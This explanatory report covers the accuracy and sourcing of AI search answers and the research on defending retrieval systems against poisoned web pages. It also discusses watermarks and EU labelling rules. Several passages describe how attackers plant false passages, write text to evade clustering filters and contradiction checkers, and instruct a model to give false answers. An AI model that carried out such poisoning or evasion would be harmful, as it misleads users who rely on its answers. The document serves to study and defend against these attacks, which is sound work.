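The overall improvement is probably too large to be due to chance, but the six-point change in accuracy could be, because the samples were small. The BBC also used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second. The switch did not necessarily make the second round harder, since a test described below found that paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

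ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, so it comes closest here to a test of one model on a changing web. Its accuracy didn't improve, whereas the share of Gemini's answers with accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. This fits the idea that new models produced most of the gains, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name.

The BBC's test is also poorly suited to detecting pollution, because each question asked the assistant to use BBC sources where possible. This steered it towards a reliable publisher and away from the pages most likely to mislead it. Several errors in the wider study came from old information rather than pollution. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope while also stating that he had died on 21 April. In another answer, it cited a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

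In the wider study, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. There is no earlier round to compare that figure with. It was still in use in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted it.

### Accurate answers with weaker citations

AI answers can become more accurate while their citations become less useful. Oumi, working for the New York Times, tested Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds.

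Oumi saved each overview and the text of the pages it linked to, then had one model judge whether the answer was correct and another whether the pages supported each sentence. Oumi also checked some of the judgements by hand to estimate how often the judges were wrong. The linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Combining the two measures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported:

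October: 85% × (100% − 37%) = about 54%

February: 91% × (100% − 56%) = about 40%

Someone who checked the links could therefore have confirmed fewer answers in February, even though more of the answers were right. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes".

The 56% figure includes any answer with even one unsupported detail, so it makes the problem sound worse than it is. NPR describes a separate study from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages didn't support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were made up. If each claim had an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would have a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

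Citations can support answers poorly even if the web hasn't become more polluted. A model might have learned the answer in training and cited a page that only partly covers it, or taken a detail from a page it didn't cite. Oumi's data on the sources offer only weak evidence of a problem. The Decoder reports that Facebook was the second most cited site and appeared in 7% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

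Citations had been a weakness for some time. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test in which researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the top three results.

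ChatGPT's search tool answered all 200 questions, but only 28% of its answers were completely right and 57% were completely wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

Those tools are now out of date. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) claims that the numbers haven't improved, but it relies on newer studies that asked different questions, not on a repeat of the Tow Center's test. The BBC did see progress on one simple measure, with the number of answers lacking a direct link to a source falling from 25 in its first round to one in its second. The Oumi results suggest that the harder problem is now whether the linked page supports what the answer says.

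### Separating the web from the models

Even a perfectly consistent audit measures the combined effect of everything that changed between rounds. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between NewsGuard's audits, developers made chatbots answer more questions and gave them access to the web. Both changes made some answers more accurate but caused others to spread falsehoods. When an audit draws its questions from current news, their difficulty changes too.

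Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose that an AI system retrieves polluted results for some questions and clean results for the rest:

total error = (polluted share × error on polluted results) + (clean share × error on clean results)

Suppose that at first 10% of questions bring up polluted results, and the system gets 40% of those wrong and 5% of the others, for a total error of 8.5%. Later, the polluted share doubles to 20%, but a better model gets only 20% of those questions wrong and still 5% of the others, so the total error falls slightly, to 8.0%.

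To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test both models on both versions of the web, with the same questions. In this example, they would find:

| | Old web (10% polluted) | New web (20% polluted) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8.5% wrong | 12.0% wrong |
| New model | 6.5% wrong | 8.0% wrong |

An ordinary audit compares only the old model on the old web (8.5% error) with the new model on the new web (8.0%). The change in the web added 3.5 points of error for the old model (top row) but only 1.5 for the new one, so the measured effect of the web depends on which model is used. On the old web, switching to the new model removed two points of error (first column).

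Comparing AI answers drawn from older and newer versions of the web is hard with commercial products, because companies retire old models and don't share old copies of their search indexes. Researchers could use open-weight models and dated snapshots from Common Crawl, but they would have to build their own ranking system and choose questions whose answers hadn't changed. They would also need a copy of the newer snapshot with the polluted pages removed. Otherwise they would be measuring the effect of all new pages, including good ones.

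Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. The original RAG experiment ran one model on two dated copies of Wikipedia. The NAVER experiment kept its models fixed while spam filled the pool, and accuracy changed little. In the *Spiral of Silence* run with improving models, an audit of accuracy alone would have been entirely favorable, even though human-written text nearly disappeared from the top results.

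Some errors have little to do with bad sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which chatbots had trouble judging political claims even though NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of their cited sources as generally credible. Most were older claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already covered, so good sources were easier to find than they would be for breaking news.

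### Where answers are least reliable

The best systems now correctly answer about nine in ten factual questions about well-covered subjects. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers wrote from each day's BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6% and Grok 4 95.0%. Scores were 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a check without multiple-choice options, which is closer to how people ask questions.

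Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79% for the BBC's Hindi service and between 89% and 91% for its other five regional services. The models could read Hindi well, but their search systems often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad subject. For example, one chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%, but the chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

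Across all languages, over 70% of the wrong answers occurred because the model failed to find a relevant page or used a different source with different facts. When a model found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. This suggests that failing to find good pages may harm everyday news answers more than planted bad pages do. Some pages are missing because the BBC blocks AI companies from copying its site, and Claude, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC.

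False claims are also more common outside English. For NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time. In the NATO study of Latvia's election, hostile-state sources were also far more common in Russian-language answers.

Breaking news is a problem for chatbots mainly when the facts keep changing or rumours spread before reliable reports appear. In the EBU's study, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The high scores in the Stanford test show that chatbots can handle same-day news when a reliable outlet has already published the answer.

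Chatbots make a different kind of error with rules that vary by place. The British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable, but that several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Some also gave old policies or figures as current. People looking for a local service face similar risks, as the fake shops and wrong helpline numbers showed.

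On obscure subjects, a single reliable page may not be enough to make AI answers accurate. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after the charity published articles about them. Fact-checks may help more once they enter a model's training data, according to research by Wack and others that NPR describes.

Chatbots also do much worse when the question contains a mistake. The Stanford researchers added one false detail to each question in a set about US and Canadian news. The four leading models they tested had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but with the false details, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. People are more likely to make such mistakes about subjects they don't know well, which are the subjects they most need to look up.

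## Can an AI system give sound answers from polluted sources?

In Stanford's test on everyday news, chatbots almost always answered correctly once they had found the right page. Answering correctly is harder when sources are polluted, because the right page may be retrieved alongside several false ones. In laboratory tests, some defences against pollution keep most answers right when one passage in ten is false. Most defences do much worse when more than half the passages are false, and those that rely on how many pages agree count ten copies of one page as ten independent pages.

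### Choosing which pages to retrieve

A search system can keep a bad page away from the model by ranking it lower. Corrections for source bias try to remove the advantage that some retrievers give to machine-written text. Huang and colleagues shrank that advantage by changing a retriever's training, but this made it somewhat worse at finding relevant passages. *Perplexity Trap* proposes a correction that needs no retraining. It estimates how much a page's predictability has raised its relevance score and subtracts that amount. If predictability isn't the main cause of the bias, as later tests suggest, the correction subtracts the wrong thing. Neither method checks whether a page is true, so a false page that fits the query can still rank first.

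Ranking sources by credibility addresses the problem more directly. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2004 method in which people vet a small set of websites by hand and trust spreads along the links from those sites. Sites far from the vetted ones rank much lower. Spam tends to rank low because reputable sites seldom link to it, but so does a gardener's new blog that nobody has linked to yet. A site's reputation is also a poor guide to the reliability of a stranger's new comment on it.

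Exclusion lists block known bad sites but miss new sites and copies on other domains, which may be why GDI's list made little difference to how often Claude agreed with Kremlin claims. Blocking whole platforms catches more bad pages but also removes more useful ones. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the Reddit attack on research agents, but their reports lost first-hand accounts.

A trusted-source list blocks every site that nobody has approved. This suits a hospital that wants answers only from its own guidelines. On the open web, it would shut out a new local newspaper, or a patients' group that notices a side effect before the regulator does. It would also exclude people who disagree with the approved sources, including those who turn out to be right. The loss could be large, because most errors in the Stanford test already came from failing to find or use the right page. Approved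 sources also contain mistakes. A list that accepted peer-reviewed journals would have let in the Cureus paper on bixonimania.

### Filtering passages before the model reads them

The next chance to stop a false passage comes after retrieval. One old idea is to discard text with unusually high perplexity. This catches the strings of odd words that some attacks use to fool a retriever, but it works poorly against falsehoods written by a language model, because such text is easy to predict. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of genuine and planted passages and found that the two ranges overlapped considerably. A filter strict enough to catch most of the planted passages would therefore remove many genuine ones. It would also miss misprints, since a wrong dilution rate reads as smoothly as the right one.

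Yu and colleagues suggest flagging pages that are very fluent but cite few sources before they enter the index. This might catch content farms, but it might also catch a gardener's well-written account of testing twelve kinds of grass, which has no sources to cite because the tests are the gardener's own.

TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages instead. Attackers often generate several texts for the same question with the same instructions, so the texts have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The system sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group if its passages share so much wording that they look like near-copies. The wording check is meant to keep the system from discarding honest passages that happen to be grouped with a single planted one.

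This filter works much better against several planted passages than against one. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions people had typed into Google, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model:

| Share of passages planted | False answers, no defence | False answers, filter alone | False answers, full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one passage) | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
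| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The full system adds a second stage, in which the model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training. This stage probably explains why the system still got 83% of the questions right when every passage was planted and supported only false answers. Most of the right answers must have come from the model's training, which would not help with questions about events too recent to be included in it, such as an accident that happened this morning.

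*SeCon-RAG* (2025), a later defence, also treats tight clusters as suspicious. It describes removing documents whose embeddings lie too close to the centre of their cluster, before the retriever makes its selection. But honest text can form tight clusters too, and if forty newspapers print the same agency report about a product recall, their pages will look like a coordinated campaign.

Filters can remove more honest pages than planted ones even when their error rates look low. If 50 of 1,000 retrieved pages are planted, a filter that removes 80% of the planted pages and 5% of the honest ones will remove 40 planted pages and about 48 honest ones. In the test with Llama, using TrustRAG's filter alone lowered accuracy on unpolluted passages from 71% to 65%.

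### Comparing pages with what the model already knows

A model can also check its sources against what it learned in training. In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes a short passage from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. It then reads this passage alongside the retrieved ones, each labelled with where it came from. It groups the passages that agree, sets aside irrelevant ones, proposes an answer from each group and picks the answer it rates most reliable.

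Researchers tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. For 19.2% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right either from memory or with ordinary retrieval, but not both. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and retrieval in 52.6%, so always trusting one or the other would have been right only about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of them.

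These figures account for most of the improvement in the system's overall accuracy:

gain from conflicts = 19.2% × (80% − 52.6%) = about 5.3 percentage points

The measured gain was 6.2 points, from 55.5% with ordinary retrieval to 61.7%, and the model had less than 5% more text to process.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. It answered Zachary Levi from memory, but four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model then chose Jason Lee, the correct answer, with 95% confidence, citing confirmation from multiple sources. It would probably have reasoned the same way if one person had written all four passages.

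A model's memory can also be out of date. If a country elected a new president last week, the model's training data points to the old one, and so do thousands of older pages. Checking pages against memory could then lead the model to reject the only correct one.

### What a vote can guarantee

None of the defences described so far is proven to work, so an attacker might always find a wording that gets through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this problem by limiting how much any one passage can influence the answer, whatever its text.

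RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so that a false passage can't affect how the model reads the others. It then combines the answers, which for a multiple-choice question means counting votes. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". For these, RobustRAG picks out keywords from the answers and keeps those that appear in enough of them. It counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a page that repeats "Mount Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

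Suppose ten passages vote 7 to 3 for the right answer. If an attacker changes one of the seven, the vote becomes 6 to 4, and the right answer still wins. Changing two gives a tie at 5 to 5. Each change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so the result is safe as long as:

winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2 × number of passages changed

Here the lead is 4, so the vote is safe against one corrupted passage but not two. If the three wrong passages each gave a different answer, the right answer would lead 7 to 1, and it would still lead 5 to 3 after two of its passages were corrupted.

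Adding a page differs slightly from changing one, because the new page pushes the lowest-ranked page off the list. In the worst case, the removed page had voted for the right answer, and the count again becomes 6 to 4. If it had voted for the wrong answer, the count stays at 7 to 3.

Xiang and colleagues call a test question certified when they can prove that no text in the corrupted passages could make the answer wrong. This requires knowing the right answer. When a user asks a question whose answer isn't known in advance, the count can show that changing a few passages wouldn't alter the winning answer, but not that this answer is true.

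In tests on 100 news questions with Mistral-7B, another small model, RobustRAG got 71% right on unpolluted passages, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. It was certified to get at least 38% right against any attack using one planted passage, or 71% in a multiple-choice version. When the researchers planted a false passage, RobustRAG still got 72% right, while ordinary retrieval fell to 16%. The certified share drops to zero if half the passages are false.

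A 7 to 3 vote is also more favorable than real search results are likely to produce. Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of the passages they collected from Google contained the answer word for word, depending on the set of questions. RobustRAG ignores passages that don't help, so perhaps two or three out of ten would count toward the vote. A 3 to 0 lead would survive one changed vote, but a 2 to 0 lead would become a 1 to 1 tie.

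### The answers lost to isolation

Reading each passage separately has a cost when the answer requires facts from several pages. Zhou and colleagues compared RobustRAG with other defences on GPT-4o, using both simple questions and questions that need several facts. These are the shares of correct answers with unpolluted passages and with one planted passage:

| Method | Simple questions, unpolluted | Simple questions, one planted | Several facts, unpolluted | Several facts, one planted |
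|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory alone | 76% | – | 64% | – |
| Ordinary retrieval | 76% | 56% | 82% | 52% |
| RobustRAG | 45% | 39% | 54% | 51% |
| Astute RAG | 81% | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| TrustRAG | 84% | 83% | 84% | 84% |

Without any attack, RobustRAG scored 28 points lower than ordinary retrieval on questions that need several facts. The measured loss on simple questions is less reliable, because Shen and colleagues found a loss of only about 6 points when they tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini on such questions with passages from Google.

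The table also overstates how well the two defences that use memory would work in practice, because people tend to search for things that a model doesn't know. GPT-4o answered 76% of the simple questions correctly without reading anything, so retrieval added nothing on average, and a system could resist the attack by ignoring its sources.

Estimates of the extra computing time also differ. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, while Zhou and colleagues found that it took 11 to 12 times as long, perhaps because they generated the separate answers one after another. TrustRAG and Astute RAG took roughly twice as long as ordinary retrieval.

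### When ten pages copy one source

RobustRAG's certificate covers a set number of corrupted passages, but it doesn't measure how many people or how much effort it would take to corrupt them. Suppose that in the 7 to 3 vote, three of the seven correct passages are a gardening guide and two rewrites of it. If the guide's owner introduces a mistake and both rewrites copy it, three votes change and the wrong answer wins 6 to 4. A certificate against one corrupted passage would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover this case because a single source corrupted three passages.

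To protect against a bad source, the lead must be more than twice the number of retrieved pages that depend on that source. With a lead of 4, one bad source can force a tie if two of the otherwise correct pages depend on it.

Attackers can plant false passages cheaply, since Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts from a GEO seller for $14. Not all 13 would reach the same list of ten results, but two or three would be enough to defeat a defence that tolerates only one false passage. False passages can also spread without an attacker, because websites copy each other's mistakes in good faith.

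The obvious remedy is to count each source once, however many pages repeat it. This is easy when the copies are word for word, but much harder when a model has rewritten the text, because two rewrites of one guide may share fewer phrases than two independent reports of the same football match. Counting each website once doesn't solve the problem, since one operator can run many sites. A system would need information about where each page got its facts, which most pages don't record.

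TrustRAG's filter and RobustRAG's vote also treat copies in opposite ways. Given five near-identical passages, TrustRAG might discard them all as a likely attack, while RobustRAG might count five votes for their answer. TrustRAG could therefore wrongly discard accurate copies of a recall notice, and RobustRAG could wrongly count planted passages.

### Using rank to settle disagreements

Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank because attackers can manipulate it. But Shen and colleagues argue that it is harder to get a false page to the top of the results than to the bottom. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, therefore gives higher-ranked pages more weight when sources disagree.

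Like RobustRAG, it has the model answer from each passage separately. A second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages, so it would choose {1, 2, 3} over {1, 2, 5}. The answering model then reads the full text of the chosen passages, which preserves details that keywords would lose.

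Shen and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on news questions and short biographies. They replaced one passage in ten with a false one, either at the top of the list or at the bottom. The news scores are percentages of correct answers, and the biography scores are GPT-4o's ratings out of 100:

| Method | News, unpolluted | News, false passage first | News, false passage last | Biographies, unpolluted | Biographies, false passage first | Biographies, false passage last |
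|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77 | 45 | 55 | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 61 | 61 | 65 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 79 | 80 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing on unpolluted passages and resisted the attack at least as well as RobustRAG. With Mistral-7B, it increased the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

For longer lists, the system draws random pairs of passages, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the answers from those pairs. When Shen and colleagues put one malicious passage among 50, it reached the final selection for 61% of questions if it ranked first, 12% if it ranked 25th and under 1% if it ranked last. The method therefore protects least against a malicious passage in first place, which is where an attack works best. In FORGE, a single altered page rarely fooled a model unless it ranked first. First place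 was also within the public's reach in Luo and Chen's shopping searches, where ordinary users had written 52% of the top-ranked pages, about twice their share of those ranked second.

Shen and colleagues also reordered the passages with a separate reranker instead of using Google's ranking, because Google had returned only short extracts. The reranker measures how well a text fits the question, and an attacker can write a passage to score well on that measure. The experiments show what happens when a false passage is in a given position, but not how hard it is to get it there.

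ReliabilityRAG also has a guarantee, but with more conditions than RobustRAG's. If at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance of selecting a corrupted passage approaches zero as the number of passages grows. The proof assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. Copies undermine this assumption, because a checker that misses the contradiction between a false page and one rewrite will probably miss it for the other rewrites too.

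Copies also affect the team's test with several malicious passages. Most of the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, so the researchers replaced those with GPT-4o's rewrites of passages that did. With four of the ten passages then under attack, ReliabilityRAG got about 52% of the news questions right and RobustRAG about 26%. But the other six passages were largely rewrites, each counted as a separate vote, and real pages on a disputed question may not agree as closely.

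A majority can also be wrong without any attack. If nine pages give last year's dosage and one gives the corrected figure, the largest consistent set leaves out the correction. For questions with several reasonable answers, Shen and colleagues suggest a future system could look for more than one large set and present each view. That would preserve some of the variety that a vote removes, but a large enough campaign could also get its claim presented as one of the views.

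*PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent defence, samples several sets of three passages from the eight it retrieves and combines their embeddings into a single representation that a few bad passages should not distort. Its default test plants one bad passage among the eight (a fifth, rounded down). This is a fair test against an isolated false page, but a weak one against a campaign that gets three or four pages into the same results.

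### Searching again

When sources conflict, a careful person looks for one with first-hand knowledge. The website owner did this by checking the "Authenticity Update" against Google's own list. An AI system could also trace a claim back to the official record, the original study or the person quoted. If ten pages all led back to one blog post, it could then count them as a single source.

Existing systems can search again, but often to find more relevant passages rather than to check for false ones. Shen and colleagues describe one in which a separate model evaluates whether the retrieved passages are good enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the system searches more widely. This helps with irrelevant results, but a well-written falsehood could easily pass the check because it answers the question directly.

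Models don't always search further when they need to. GPT-5 barely searched more when Shah and Ozgur planted a false article, and the agent in the PoisonedRAG tests gave the planted answer more than half the time even though it could search repeatedly. In neither experiment was the model told to find primary sources, so a system designed to do that might perform better. It would take longer and still need judgement, since the primary source for a weedkiller's safety may be the company that sells it.

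### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong simply because it was tested against an attack designed before the defence existed. Unlike filters and comparisons, RobustRAG's certificate avoids this problem because it covers any text an attacker might write, as long as the number of corrupted passages stays within the limit.

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG against planted passages with varied arguments and styles, which should be harder to spot as a cluster. With a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the attack succeeded only 1% to 9% of the time. But the passages were not optimised to resemble the honest ones. Shen and colleagues object that real attackers would try to do this, and that their passages would then not form a separate cluster.

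Shen and colleagues also attacked their own system. They noticed that the contradiction checker rarely detects a conflict between "A" and "A or B", so they planted a passage that told the model to answer "A or B", where B was false. When this passage ranked first, it reached the final selection for 72% of questions, up from 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually answered A when it also had the other passages. They leave open a more dangerous version, in which a page seems harmless when the model reads it alone but misleads the model when other pages are present.

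The designers of a defence have limited time, and perhaps limited motivation, to try to break it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a range of defences in their 2025 benchmark of poisoning attacks and concluded that current techniques don't give robust protection.

### Do stronger models resist better?

Stronger models are often better at resisting planted falsehoods when they can answer correctly without the sources. In Zhou and colleagues' test on simple questions, one planted passage produced the false answer 73% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 39% with GPT-4o. With the TrustRAG defence, the rates fell to 9% and 4%. A defence that has the model judge its sources also depends on how well the model can do so. When Shen and colleagues topped the list of sources with a passage instructing the model to give a false answer, the accuracy of one such defence, Astute RAG, on news questions fell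 from 66% to 3% with a very small Llama model, but only from 60% to 45% with GPT-4o-mini.

The advantage shrinks or disappears on unfamiliar subjects. GPT-5 did badly on the invented internets, and in FORGE the larger of two Gemini models was easier to fool. FORGE also provides the best evidence about defences on recent models and live search results, and none of the four defences it tested was adequate. The papers that introduced TrustRAG, Astute RAG, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG tested only models released in 2024 or earlier. Today's models might make better use of these methods, but the older scores don't show whether they do.

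Developers can combine several defences, though the benefits don't simply multiply, because the same false page can get past all of them. Three filters that each let through 20% of false pages would together let through only 0.8% if their mistakes were unrelated. But a fluent, false post on a respected forum about a product launched last week has normal perplexity, a credible host and nothing in the model's training to contradict it. If a few other sites have copied it, it may also win a vote among sources.

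| Stage | Defence | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Correcting source bias | Unearned ranking gains for machine-written text | False pages that fit the query | Sometimes less relevant results |
| Retrieval | Ranking by credibility | Spam on little-known sites | False posts on respected sites | New and small sites rank lower |
| Retrieval | Exclusion list | Known bad sites | New domains and copies elsewhere | Useful pages on blocked platforms |
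| Retrieval | Trusted-source list | Unapproved sites | Errors in approved sources | New, small and dissenting sources |
| Before reading | Perplexity filter | Garbled attack text | Fluent falsehoods and honest mistakes | Some unusual but honest writing |
| Before reading | Clustering filter (TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG) | Several similar planted passages | A single planted passage, or varied ones that resemble honest text | Honest passages that resemble each other |
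| Answering | Comparison with memory (Astute RAG) | Falsehoods about familiar subjects | New or obscure subjects | About twice the time in one test; may reject recent corrections |
| Answering | Separate answers and a vote (RobustRAG) | Any text in a limited number of passages | Copied sources and false majorities | 1.2 to 12 times the time; answers that need several pages |
| Answering | Contradiction check and rank (ReliabilityRAG) | A minority of false passages, especially low-ranked ones | False pages at the top; copied sources | Less than half a second extra for ten passages in one test; minority views |
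| Answering | Searching for primary sources | Copied claims that lead back to a weak source | Subjects with no reliable primary source | More searches and a slower answer |

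## Can polluted pages be labelled, removed or made unprofitable?

The defences built into AI systems leave polluted pages online, where another system can find them. Other measures target the pages themselves. The European Union now requires AI companies to mark the text their products generate, Google can remove spam from its search results, and Wikipedia's editors have banned most machine-written text. Most of these rules depend on how or why somebody made a page, which is easier to regulate than whether its content is true.

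### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. Often several words are about equally good, such as "large" and "big", and a watermark makes the choice between them slightly less random. In a simple design, the model uses a secret key and the last few words to divide its vocabulary into two halves, then favours one half. The division changes at every word, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count how many words came from the favoured halves. Google's SynthID, which marks text from Gemini, uses a more elaborate method in which candidate words compete in a knockout tournament and the key helps decide each match.

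Without a watermark, about half the words should come from the favoured half. In a 200-word text that means about 100, and chance would produce 117 or more only about 1% of the time. Suppose a detector flags any text that reaches 117, and the model leans just enough to take 61% of its words from the favoured half:

| 200-word text | Expected favoured words | Chance the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
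| Written by a person | 100 | 1% |
| Watermarked | 122 | about 80% |
| Watermarked, then a quarter of the words changed | 109 | about 15% |

The last row assumes that each division depends on the previous two words. A word then contributes to the signal only if it and the previous two words are unchanged, so changing a quarter of the words at random leaves 0.75³, or 42%, of the signal.

OpenAI's watermark may work differently, but its results are similar. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Longer texts are easier to detect after editing, and it would still catch about 60% of 800-word articles with the same proportion of words changed.

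A watermark survives copying and pasting because the words stay the same. It mostly disappears when another model paraphrases the text, and many content farms produce their pages this way. It is also weak in text that leaves little choice of words, such as a table of doses. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject some critics' claim that watermarks make AI writing worse.

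### Signed records

A provenance record is attached to a file rather than hidden in its words. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that follows the standard records which tool made the file and how it was later edited. It then adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. If a single character in the file changes, the hash no longer matches.

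Signed metadata works for images and PDFs, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that free-form text can't carry it, so a paragraph pasted from a signed PDF into a blog loses the metadata. The guide also describes two optional backups. An AI company can log what its system generates, or store a fingerprint of each output, a condensed description that may still match after some editing.

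None of these methods would let a search system count ten copies of one source as a single source. The EU doesn't require AI companies to record a full history of a text's origins and changes, according to European Commission guidelines (2026). A search engine might therefore detect that Claude wrote all ten pages, but not that they came from the same gardening guide. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) had asked for stronger protection of such records in its comments on a draft of the EU's code.

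### Why a missing mark proves little

Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, in line with the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web. If half of those came from products that add watermarks, and half of the watermarks survived editing, a detector could find 60 of the 240. Of the 940 pages without a detectable mark, 180 would still be machine-written. Finding no mark would therefore lower the chance that a page is machine-written only from 24% to 19%.

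Finding a watermark is more informative, but a search engine would have to look for many companies' watermarks. If it ran 20 detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages, and their mistakes were independent, about 18% of those pages would set off at least one. Reducing these false alarms would require much stricter cut-offs, which would miss more machine-written text.

Access to the detectors is another obstacle. AI companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). Its examples do not include search engines, although the European Commission's guidelines list them among the groups the marks should help.

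When a detector finds a mark in a text, this shows only that a certain company's system produced it. The mark doesn't show who asked for the text, and EU guidelines discourage collecting that information. It also doesn't show whether the text is accurate, since a correct repair manual and a fake product review from the same chatbot carry the same mark. Similarly, a signature can prove that a company published a safety claim about its weedkiller, but not that the claim is true.

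### Detectors as filters

Detectors that look for typical machine phrasing need no cooperation from AI companies, so a search engine could use one to remove pages that nobody has marked. Suppose a detector catches 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If one page in ten is false regardless of who wrote it, filtering the same 1,000 pages would remove about 18 false pages and 162 accurate ones, leaving the remaining pages as likely to be false as before.

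The filter does better if machine-written pages are false more often. If 30% of them are false, compared with 10% of human pages, it removes about 53 false pages and 128 accurate ones, and the share of pages that are false falls from 15% to 12%. Nobody has measured the real difference in accuracy. The detector used as a filter in the *Spiral of Silence* simulation also removed useful human pages.

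Detectors also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of them as machine-written. Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes, but one with an overall error rate of 1% can still have a much higher rate for one group. Unlike a student, who can appeal to a teacher, the owner of a small website may never find out why its visitors disappeared. It is safer to use detectors to choose pages for a person to check.

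### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign this voluntary code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with each other's. Companies that break the Act's transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

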